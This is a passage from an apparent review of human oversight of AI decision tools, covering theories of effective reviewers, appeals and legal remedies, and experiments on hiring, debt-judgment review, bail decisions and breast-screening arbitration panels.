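Sterz and colleagues take the individual reviewer more seriously than Green does and ask what would make one effective. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. A person can reliably do that only if four conditions hold: some available action would avert the risk, the person knows about that action, they are able to carry it out, and they want to.

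- *Causal power*: the reviewer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't count, and neither does an objection that managers ignore as a matter of course.
- *Epistemic access*: the reviewer knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose a remedy.
- *Self-control*: the reviewer can decide on an action and follow it through. Someone who has hardly slept may fail this condition, as may anyone whose job is so dull that their mind wanders.
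- *Fitting intentions*: the reviewer wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. A racist who overrides an admissions system to keep out highly ranked applicants of colour may meet the other three conditions and still fail this one.

On their account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. It seems to follow that an agency can't fairly blame a caseworker for an error if he was never given the information he needed to recognise it.

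The paper also lists 16 factors that help or hinder reviewers. One of them, accountability, can do both. Having to explain their decisions can make reviewers more attentive. But if they must file a report each time they override the system, and doubt that they can explain themselves well, they may stop overriding it. Following the EDPS's advice to record and analyse every override could therefore improve an agency's records but reduce the number of corrections.

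A critic could call the definition nearly circular. A reviewer needs "sufficient" knowledge, and knowledge is sufficient if it enables him to reduce the risk, so we may only be able to tell whether he had it by seeing whether he succeeded. Sterz and colleagues say that the vagueness is deliberate, because overseeing a factory robot takes different powers from overseeing an admissions tool. The conditions are probably most useful for diagnosing why oversight failed. Dana's caseworker had the authority to pay her, and nothing suggests that he was exhausted or ill-intentioned, but he didn't know that two payments in a month can come from one job. Giving him more power to override the system would not have fixed that.

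An overseer's causal power also extends only to particular things. The caseworker had power over Dana's claim but not over the comparison rule. Sterz and colleagues suggest that, for an admissions tool, it might be enough if the reviewer can disregard an output and report problems to the provider. Later applicants benefit only if the provider acts on those reports.

### Institutionalised distrust

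Laux shares Green's doubts but draws his answer from democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka observed that people can reasonably trust a democracy because its institutions are designed on the assumption that officials may not deserve trust. Elections, courts and divided powers all protect against bad officials. Laux applies this idea both to overseers who help make the decision and to those who check it afterwards, since either may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. He proposes six principles, mainly for public bodies.

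| Principle | What it would mean in practice | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The agency gives reasons for using the tool and evidence that its overseers can do their job | People may disagree about what counts as success |
| Periodical mandates | Auditors rotate, so they depend less on pleasing a client | New auditors have less experience |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide, so one corrupt or biased member can't settle the matter | Groups can polarise or amplify their members' errors |
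| Limited competence of institutions | No single oversight body holds all the power, and bodies of similar expertise check one another | Power may pass to a less expert body |
| Justiciability and accountability | Affected people can appeal, or go to court when oversight fails | They need to know how it failed |
| Transparency | The agency publishes how its oversight works and how well it performs | Lay readers must be able to understand it |

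Laux uses the principle of collective decisions to criticise the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match. A second person gives some protection against one with bad motives, but he thinks two are too few to benefit from pooling their judgement. He argues that legislators should have required a third person if they wanted greater accuracy.

Laux expects every applicable principle to improve incentives. He is much less sure about competence, and thinks rotating auditors could reduce it. His scheme therefore looks more effective against an auditor who wants to keep a client than against a caseworker who misreads a payslip. Dana's claim went to a panel of two, but both members began with the caseworker's suspicious note.

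One objection to human oversight is that the overseers also need oversight. If we distrust the caseworker, we should also distrust the appeal officer, then the auditor who checks the appeal officer, and so on. Laux partly avoids this regress by having bodies at the same level check each other, which needs no final authority. He also claims only that his principles should prevent the worst outcomes and improve performance, not that they remove all risk. The regress is still a practical problem, because every additional check costs money and delays payments that people need for rent.

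### One appeal or many

People can use an appeal to raise facts that no dashboard would show, as Dana did with her paydays, and her appeal also got her the money.

An appellant sees only her own letter. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 6 per cent of claimants in one ethnic group and 3 per cent in another. Every wrongly flagged person gets the same letter, and no single file shows the difference in error rates. Appeal officers could correct every case that reached them without learning that one group was wrongly flagged twice as often as the other.

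Alfrink and colleagues accept that appeals place a burden on individuals and handle decisions one at a time. They collect several remedies from the literature. Third parties could act for appellants, groups could obtain explanations together, and organisations could publish individual appeals so that people could compare their treatment and find others in the same position.

Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, describe a case in which people did find each other. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, gave workers no way to share what they knew about the people who commissioned jobs. Researchers built Turkopticon, a tool that exposed bad conduct by commissioners, and workers used it to press together for better jobs. (The workers' complaint was mostly about other people, so the parallel with a benefits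 tool is loose.)

Collective challenge also has weaknesses. Benefit claimants may not want their finances in a public register, even without their names. A statistic about a group also doesn't show that any particular refusal was wrong. Some people in the group with the 6 per cent error rate will have undeclared income, so no court could order the agency to pay all of them based on that rate.

The best reply is that a collective finding can justify suspending the flag and reopening the files, but someone must still decide each claim on its own facts. An agency needs individual appeals so that Dana doesn't have to wait for a pattern to emerge, and it needs statistics because appeals alone would keep missing the disparity.

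### Who can set a rule in motion

All these designs assume that the affected person can start the process. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) argue in *Between Niti and Nyaya* that this person often can't, even where the government has written plenty of rules. They distinguish an agency's duty, which officials enforce through the chain of command, from a right that the affected person can invoke. They propose four questions for any law or policy: who is affected, what harm is tracked, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct the decision. A government can answer the first two thoroughly and still give the person no way to complain or get the decision corrected.

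Gaikwad and colleagues tested the idea on North Carolina by interviewing nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council and reading the state's documents alongside reports from 18 other states. State agencies there must keep inventories of their AI systems and notify people whom AI may affect, but the policy requiring notice expressly creates no enforceable right. The researchers found no AI-specific right in force to challenge or correct a decision involving the state's own systems.

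The available remedies also depend on the kind of harm. Someone depicted in an AI-generated private image can sue for damages. For errors in benefit decisions, the state's plan recommends that a person make the final determination. For unequal access to AI, which has no culprit and no single victim, there are programmes such as literacy training but no way to complain. Harms that appear only in aggregate could easily lack a complaints process too.

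Claimants can already appeal under ordinary benefit law, with a county hearing, a state hearing and then the courts, and a defender of the state could point to this in reply. Gaikwad and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that duties on agencies can work without private rights. They argue that a person who doesn't know AI was involved has little reason to bring it up. She might still win, as Dana did, but the hearing would then be less likely to expose the tool. Their evidence comes from one state, and they did not interview any residents.

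### Appeals as a source of legitimacy

Most of the arguments so far value appeals because they correct errors. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, concludes that a credible second look can also help make an AI-supported decision acceptable. He uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, to mean the belief among people subject to power that its holders exercise it rightfully. Accuracy alone doesn't produce that belief. Research on procedural justice suggests that people are more willing to accept even an unwelcome decision when they have had a say and received reasons they can follow.

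But people can accept a bad system. Abiri himself cites a study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that the outward forms of law, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made even online censorship seem more legitimate. In the same way, a polite appeals office could calm claimants while the tool kept making the same mistake. Green makes a similar complaint about reviewers.

Abiri proposes conditions for making a second look more than a formality. The provider must not control which cases reviewers may hear, and reviewers need guaranteed access to the record, including material about the model where the reasoning depends on it. Deadlines should be short and public, and silence should not count as a refusal. He also wants a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes, with regular reviews of recurring problems. If Dana's agency kept such a register,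 an outsider could check whether a run of reversals over four-weekly pay had led to a fix. Abiri does not report a trial of these proposals.

Gaikwad and colleagues warn of "legitimacy before protection", the risk that inventories and published plans may win public trust before anyone has a binding way to challenge a decision. They don't claim that this has happened in North Carolina, but their prediction can be checked there. The state's plan sets dates for a public feedback mechanism (December 2026) and for telling benefit claimants about AI use (March 2027). If the state is simply working in stages, the feedback mechanism should name an office with power to act, and the notice to claimants should give them a way to appeal. If officials instead cite the inventories as a reason to wait, the worry will look justified.

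## Experiments on individual reviewers

Green's case against relying on reviewers and the more hopeful account by Sterz and colleagues both depend on how well one person can spot an AI's mistakes. Experiments can measure this by comparing a person alone, an AI alone and the two together.

It is important to compare people alone, the AI alone and the two together, because someone who decides better with an AI than without it may still do worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination tended to do better than either. By the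 standards of Gaube and colleagues, synergy was therefore the exception. The experiments below are more recent or closer to real decisions about people.

### Hiring and lending with a biased AI

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether professionals correct an AI that discriminates. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which had three steps.

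First, 528 members of the public in Germany and Italy played the part of applicants. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 points, which the researchers turned into 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers trained AI models to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" AI used age, education, income, a questionnaire-based interview score, gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

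Finally, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each made 12 choices between two applicants. Recruiters earned more if the applicant they chose did more sums, and bankers earned more if theirs repaid more. About a third decided alone, a third saw grades from the fair AI and a third saw grades from the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

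Most of the professionals paid little attention to either AI. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and they followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. This cost them money. Bankers with the generic AI got back 110 points on average, about the same as bankers with no AI, but would have got back 120 by following its advice. Recruiters with the generic AI hired people who did 60 sums, but could have hired people who did 65.

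The professionals who decided alone chose applicants no better than chance, so they had little basis for telling when the AI was wrong. That limits how far the study applies to someone like Dana's caseworker, who had payslips in front of him and could have worked out the answer.

The AI still influenced whom the professionals chose. Without it, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic AI, choices shifted towards men and away from Italians. The report is inconsistent about how far the shift towards men went. Its summary describes a new bias against women, while its detailed analysis finds that the bias against men shrank overall and reversed among male professionals. On either reading, the reviewers did not filter out the AI's preferences. The fair AI ignored nationality, but German professionals who used it still chose fewer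 Italians, so it did not remove their own bias.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, concludes that the reviewers showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. The Commission's EU Policy Lab accurately reports in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that overseers were just as likely to follow advice whether or not the AI was fair, but this is easily misread as blind obedience. Its earlier account of the same study (2024) says, also accurately, that they largely ignored the advice.

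Reviewers were also poor judges of how much they relied on the AI. Those who said they had relied on it were no more likely to have followed it than other reviewers, so an agency that surveys its caseworkers about over-reliance may learn very little.

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals, and seven people took part in two follow-up workshops, both with Italian participants. The participants saw their role as representing their employer and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. They believed they were better than the AI at judging individual cases, although their choices had been no better than chance. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Such feedback is difficult to give in real hiring because recruiters never see how rejected applicants would have performed.

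Separate workshops with AI fairness researchers and Commission policymakers moved the discussion from the reviewer to the organisation. Their proposals included reviewing overrides for bias and monitoring the decisions that people and AI produce together, since testing the AI alone would miss what the reviewer adds. These are opinions from small groups, and nobody tested them. But the experiment gives them some support, because the preference for women disappeared only when the researchers took gender out of the model. That repair had a price: measured accuracy fell from about 92 per cent to 85 per cent. (Both figures may be flattering, because the team did not hold back separate data for a final test.)

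### Checking debt judgments in Los Angeles

If someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default. Court staff are supposed to check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, they receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year and have about four minutes for each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment. Four per cent had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, and another 10 per cent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum awarded.

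The team built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 language model. For each requirement, it reports whether the papers satisfy the law, explains why and links to the passage or table it relied on. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. They compared 204 case reviews from each group with the majority answers of trained research assistants.

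| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
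| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Sum requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

Averaged across the requirements, assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 13 seconds faster. The accuracy gain was statistically significant for the first three requirements in the table. Assisted students were also more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, by one to three percentage points. This may indicate synergy, although Worledge and colleagues do not claim the difference is statistically significant.

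The assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They also accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unassisted students had judged correctly. These errors occurred in a few cases per requirement, across most requirements. The benefit of following good advice outweighed them.

The results probably differ from those of the JRC study largely because the tasks differed. Students could check a doubtful payment date by opening the page, whereas recruiters had nothing to look up when they doubted a grade. Worledge and colleagues suggest that assistants may help most where a person can check an answer faster than find it, and the three significant gains all came on requirements that involve searching through many pages.

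The figures would probably differ in a courthouse. The students were new to the work, had up to ten minutes per case and followed a checklist that court staff do not have in that form. If time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, which could distort the results of the slower group. The sample contained no defects in two of the requirements, so the high scores on those two show only that students seldom raised false alarms. The students were also much stricter than the court, which rejected none of the 92 requests in one part of the audit even though six had serious defects.

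The trial measured decisions on single cases. A student who rejected a bad recommendation protected one debtor, but the trial didn't test whether anyone would use that rejection to improve the assistant.

### Bail decisions with and without a risk score

Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues ran their experiment in a working court in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, be arrested again or be arrested for a violent offence. Another formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the PSA.

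Suppose we call a decision wrong if the judge releases someone who then offends, or requires bail from someone who would not have offended if released. We can count the first kind of error but not the second, because we can't observe what a person given bail would have done without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) addresses this measurement problem as follows.

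1. The judge either releases a person who would have behaved well or requires bail from them unnecessarily.
2. The number of unnecessary bail decisions is therefore the number of people who would have behaved well, minus those of them the judge released.
3. We don't know how many would have behaved well. But chance alone determined when the judge saw the PSA, so the share should be the same in both groups.
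4. When we subtract one group's error rate from the other's, the unknown share cancels out.

The method gives the difference between the judge's error rates with and without the PSA, but not the rates themselves. In 1,891 cases, the difference was close to zero for missed hearings, new offences and violent offences. The judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation in about 70 per cent of cases without seeing it and 75 per cent after seeing it, but didn't get better at choosing which recommendations to overrule.

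The PSA alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring bail unnecessarily. The researchers detected no benefit from giving the judge its advice, although the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues would have suggested a gain. The first report on the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had also found little overall effect, but with signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men rated as risky. Both analyses used incomplete data from one county, so neither is conclusive.

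The group's latest analysis uses a larger sister trial in Utah, with 9,855 cases from four counties. Judges there made the first decision from written files, without a hearing. They were harsher than the PSA, requiring cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7 per cent of all cases when they did not see the PSA and 46.1 per cent when they did.

Whether that was an improvement depends on how harmful one thinks bail is. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, point out that a risk score predicts what will happen if the judge releases someone, but not whether bail would change it. Among three people with the same high score, bail could prevent an offence by one, make no difference to another and make matters worse for the third. The researchers therefore assign weights to bail, rearrest and regret over a wrong choice, and use them to compare decisions made with and without the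 PSA. The more weight they give to the harm of cash bail, the more often the decisions made with the PSA come out better. For some combinations of weights, neither set is clearly better.

This analysis assumes that the researchers have accounted for everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the outcome, which is a stronger assumption than the Wisconsin analysis needs. It is plausible in Utah because the researchers had the same files as the judges, including the police officers' sworn statements. It would have been much harder to defend if the judges had held live hearings.

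Other research on courts has reached similar conclusions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review mainly of studies from 2010 to 2025, concludes that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the tools, and there is little evidence on when those overrides help. The review is not systematic, and most of the studies are American. Some are also not randomised, so judges who use a tool may differ from those who don't in ways unrelated to the tool.

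### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Even a careful reviewer can make a good system's results worse. Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 cases and gets 20 wrong. If a reviewer corrects half of the errors but wrongly overrides 3 per cent of the correct outputs, the total number of errors rises from 20 to about 39.

- She fixes 10 of the 20 errors.
- She also overrides 3 per cent of the 980 correct outputs, which creates about 29 new errors.
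- The total rises from 20 errors to about 39.

She accepted 97 per cent of the correct outputs but still nearly doubled the number of mistakes. To break even, she would have to wrongly override no more than about 1 per cent of correct outputs, or the AI would have to be worse. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of errors she catches and *f* the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides, she reduces the total number of mistakes only when *c* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*). With her values of *c* and *f*, that happens when the AI gets more than about 57 cases in 1,000 wrong. Improving the AI can therefore turn a useful reviewer into a harmful one, even if she works as well as before.

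The Los Angeles trial gives a real example of the same arithmetic, with defective papers in place of AI errors. Only 6 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect in the record of who had owned the debt. Unassisted students found three of them, and the published rates imply that they also rejected about 22 sound records. Students with the assistant also found three but rejected only about 11 sound records, so all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

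Rare errors also give a reviewer little practice. If she handles 20 cases a day, she will see about two AI errors in a five-day week and catch one of them. Unless someone tells her afterwards which overrides were right, she has almost no way to improve.

A simple count of errors gives all mistakes equal weight, even though they often aren't equally serious. If the 10 corrections save families from losing their rent money and the 29 new errors are small overpayments, an agency could reasonably decide that the review is worth having. It could reasonably decide the opposite if the new errors were wrongful refusals.

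The numbers also affect whether the agency can use overrides to fix the system. The reviewer's log would contain about 39 overrides, only 10 of them justified. An agency that followed the EDPS's advice to analyse every override would need to separate the real faults from her mistakes, and an engineer who adjusted the model to match the whole log could easily make it worse. But if six of the 10 justified overrides concerned people paid every four weeks, someone who sorted the log by type of claimant might notice the pattern, which could make the log more useful to the agency than the corrections themselves.

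### What researchers have tried

**Explanations** have a mixed record. In studies reviewed by Worledge and colleagues, free-form explanations and those that highlight influential inputs can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. A fluent explanation may persuade readers even when it gives them nothing to check. Explanations that point to evidence look more promising because readers can test them.

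The JRC experiment and the Los Angeles trial fit that pattern but don't prove it. The JRC professionals saw how the AI graded each characteristic and their choices did not improve, while the Los Angeles students saw quotations from the case file and did better. But no group of students used the assistant without its quotations, so the trial didn't measure how much of the gain came from them. Worledge and colleagues also cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) with 206 law students. When AI highlighted passages in legal complaints, the students finished 30 per cent faster with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

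Another remedy is to make people **decide before they see the output**. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this alongside other designs that force people to think, such as making them wait for the AI's answer. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an agency that chose its interface by staff preference might well reject the better one. Deciding first probably works best when the reviewer has a real chance of reaching the right answer alone. It would have done little for the JRC recruiters, whose own first guesses were no better than chance.

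The JRC evidence suggests that warning reviewers about bias has little effect. The professionals with the generic AI knew that it took gender and nationality into account, yet they followed it as often as others followed the fair one and rated it no less fair. The two groups had different AIs as well as different messages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the warning. Still, the result is discouraging for an agency that hopes to satisfy the AI Act by telling its overseers about bias.

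The effect of training is harder to judge from these trials. Both groups in Los Angeles had the same 80 minutes of training, which presumably helped, but the design can't isolate its effect. A proper test would give trained and untrained reviewers the same tool and count both the errors they caught and the correct outputs they wrongly changed.

That double count would also help an agency set realistic goals. Telling the reviewer in the example to catch every error encourages her to override more often, when she already creates three errors for each one she fixes. She would do better with a limit on false overrides and a short list of situations where the tool is known to fail. The experiments here didn't test such goals. At Dana's agency, the list might have included only months with two paydays, and someone would have had to discover that problem first.

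## Trials of panels that settle disagreements with the AI

When a reviewer and an AI disagree, an organisation can pass the case to a panel. How such panels behave has been measured unusually well in breast screening, because several European programmes used them before AI arrived and the cancers they miss are often found within a few years.

### How a scan reaches the panel

*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual steps, though the details vary between hospitals.

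1. A first reader, usually a radiologist, examines the breast X-rays alone and decides whether to recall the woman, which means inviting her back for more tests.
2. A second reader does the same, and may look at the first reader's opinion.
3. If both see nothing suspicious, the woman goes home until her next routine screen.
4. If they disagree, one or more radiologists make the final decision. Some centres also send them the scans that both readers wanted to recall.
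5. Women who are recalled have further imaging and, if necessary, a biopsy.

British hospitals call step 4 arbitration, while Swedish ones hold a consensus discussion. These panels were useful before anyone added AI. Health Imaging reports on an Irish study in which radiologists met every two weeks to discuss women whose readers had disagreed, more than 2,500 in all. They decided that 60 per cent needed no further tests, and only eight interval cancers followed over five years. (An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one.)

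The panel sees different scans depending on whether AI replaces the second reader, joins the two readers as a third, or sorts the scans before anyone looks at them.

### Flags from the AI and flags from colleagues

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI program made by Lunit each read the scans of 54,991 women. A flag from any of the three sent the scan to a panel for a consensus discussion. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues counted what the panel did with each kind of flag.

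| Who flagged the scan | Scans discussed | Women recalled | Cancers among women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged by the AI. Yet it found cancer in a much smaller share of the women it recalled after a radiologist's flag. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers think radiologists relied less on the software than on each other, and that the trial may therefore understate what the AI could contribute.

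The percentages don't prove this. If a panel recalls only the most suspicious of the AI's flags, it will find cancer in a large share of those women even if it is right about everyone it sends home. Whether it recalled too few depends on how many of the other 1,800 women had cancer, and the researchers did not yet have that follow-up. They also acknowledge that the AI may have picked up signs that are harder for a person to see.

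Counting cancers per scan discussed gives a fairer comparison. The panel found 19 cancers among 1,886 scans that only the AI flagged and 9 among 1,858 that only one radiologist flagged. Both figures are minimums, because they leave out any cancers among the women sent home. But they give the panel no reason to treat a flag from the AI alone as weaker evidence than a flag from one radiologist alone.

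When the AI later replaced one radiologist in routine use, the share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 15.3 to 22.5 per cent, according to AuntMinnie's conference report *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings*. Reading time fell by 36 per cent, and the consensus meetings became more important. The figures come from two different periods, so other changes may explain part of the difference.

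### The MASAI trial

MASAI, also in Sweden, is a randomised trial of 105,915 women. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, an AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and also helped them detect cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The ratio was 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore met its goal of showing that AI support was not appreciably worse, but chance could explain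 the 12 per cent difference.

Other results were more clearly favourable. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, cites a significant 6.7 per cent rise in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Radiologists had 44 per cent less screen reading to do.

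MASAI compared two complete workflows, so its headline results don't measure how well radiologists settled their disagreements with the AI. An interval cancer in the AI group counts the same whether a panel dismissed a correct flag or the scan was never flagged.

### When arbitrators dismiss a correct flag

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested the panel directly. They used old scans from 45,602 women at two London screening centres, with 39 months of follow-up. In one version of the workflow they kept the decisions of both original readers. In the other they replaced the second reader with an AI program made by Google. (Several of the paper's authors work for Google, though a British public research body funded the study.)

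The two versions together produced 8,732 scans for arbitration. Twenty-two experienced readers reviewed them in changing pairs. For the AI version, each pair saw the current scan, any earlier scans, the first reader's notes and the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. They then agreed on whether to recall the woman.

After arbitration, the AI version was no worse than two human readers on sensitivity or specificity. It cut human readings by 46 per cent but moved some of the work from individual readers to the panel, as arbitrations rose by 142 per cent at one centre and 22 per cent at the other.

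The pairs removed most of the AI's false alarms, overruling it in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it recommended recalling a healthy woman. They also overruled it in 93 cases where the woman had cancer. The original programme had found 13 of those cancers at the time. Another 28 became interval cancers, and screening found the remaining 52 at the next round, three years later.

The published percentages show how much arbitration reduced the AI's performance. There were 371 women with a cancer that was found only after the screen in question.

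- With two human readers, at least one of them flagged 51 of these women, and 21 were still down for recall after arbitration.
- With the AI as second reader, the first reader or the AI flagged 124, and 31 were still down for recall.

The AI more than doubled the number of these cancers that somebody had flagged, and arbitration removed most of the advantage.

The pairs often had an understandable reason for overruling the AI. Experts had marked the cancer's true position for 84 of the 93 women whose AI result was overruled. The AI had boxed only the cancer in 24 of these women, and the cancer along with other, harmless areas in 20. In four women with more than one cancer, it had found one and missed another. In the other 36, it had boxed the wrong place, so a pair who saw nothing suspicious inside the box were correct, but the woman had cancer elsewhere.

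About three-quarters of the women whose AI flags were overruled had earlier scans, compared with about half of all the women in the AI version's arbitrations. The AI didn't analyse earlier scans, so a pair who saw no change from them may have felt safe dismissing its flag. The display also showed boxes without scores, so the pair couldn't tell a high-confidence flag from a marginal one. Warren and colleagues suggest adding confidence values and earlier scans, and telling readers afterwards which women had cancer.

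The readers knew about some of the faults. In a survey after the study, 12 of the 21 who replied said that the AI flagged too many calcifications (specks of calcium, mostly harmless), and 12 said that it was unreliable when earlier scans existed. They made these comments because the researchers asked. A panel that produces only recall decisions would not have passed them on to engineers, who could use both.

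The readers could not see another possible fault, which emerged only when the researchers sorted the results by manufacturer. On images from Siemens machines, the AI version caught a smaller share of cancers than two human readers did, though the difference is uncertain because that group included only 35 cancers. Siemens machines make up 16 per cent of those in the NHS programme but supplied only 0.9 per cent of the images used to train the AI.

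The study is also one of the few experiments on people deliberating over AI advice, but it recorded only each pair's joint decision, so we can't tell whether both readers doubted the AI or one talked the other out of a correct recall. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* comes closer to showing this. Its radiologists assessed and discussed the same scans twice, six weeks apart, once with the AI's scores and once without. But they also saw the scores while reading alone, so the scores' effect on the discussion can't be separated from their effect on first opinions. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to record each member's private view before the panel talks and again afterwards.

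### What the panel sees and which cases reach it

A panel that sees the AI's output can check what the AI found, which gives it grounds for rejecting a false alarm. It can also dismiss a correct flag because it distrusts the AI, as the London pairs may have done. The study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* shows one way to limit the AI's influence. Two radiologists first read each scan without the AI, so their initial opinions are independent of it. The AI then adds the scans it rates most risky to the consensus meeting, which is the only place where the two readers and a programme director see its results.

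**A panel that doesn't see the AI's output** can't defer to it or be prejudiced against it, but may miss a faint sign that the AI could have pointed out. The evidence on this design comes largely from simulations. Sharma and colleagues combined the first reader's decisions on past scans with an AI's, and settled disagreements using the original decisions of the hospital's arbitrators, who had never seen the AI's output. If both original readers had cleared a woman, there had usually been no arbitration, so the simulation used the second reader's opinion. Because that opinion matched the first reader's, the AI was always overruled in those cases. Such a simulation can't credit the AI with a cancer that only it had detected, or predict what a panel would do with the AI's flag.

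**A panel that meets only when readers disagree** saves time. One of the two London centres worked this way, while the other also arbitrated scans that both readers wanted to recall. With the AI as second reader, the first centre had 2,158 arbitrations and the second had 3,125, and their final accuracy was very similar. Arbitrating the agreed recalls doesn't appear to have improved accuracy much, although the centres also differed in their patients and staff.

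Neither centre arbitrated a scan that both readers had cleared. In the AI version, neither the first reader nor the AI flagged 247 of the 371 women whose cancers were found later, so no panel could have helped them, though some of these cancers may not have been visible yet. In Dana's case, the equivalent would be a caseworker who accepts the income flag without hesitation, since a disagreement panel never meets when he and the tool agree.

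The gap grows if the AI also decides which cases a person reads. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* modelled this with 122,969 Norwegian examinations, which an AI had scored from 1 to 10. If the AI alone cleared every examination scored below 10, so that no reader or panel saw them, screening would find cancer in 0.53 per cent of examinations instead of 0.61 per cent, or about 98 fewer cancers.

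Giving the AI the last word can also lead to missed cases. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* applied an AI to abnormalities that readers had already decided to recall. The AI would have prevented 30 per cent of the false recalls but reduced sensitivity from 96.7 to 91.1 per cent.

### How far experts agree

A panel can settle a dispute incorrectly, and a different panel might have decided the other way. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often that might happen in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, a preprint on clinical AI. Ten people with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 decisions that AI systems had made about heart patients, all of which another AI had already flagged as likely errors.

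The researchers report agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa was 0.28 for whether the decision contained an error at all. If the raters said "error" half the time, two of them would agree on 50 per cent of cases by chance, and a kappa of 0.28 would mean that they agreed on 64 per cent. Kappa was only 0.04 for whether the decision was unacceptable, which would mean 52 per cent agreement if the raters said "unacceptable" half the time.

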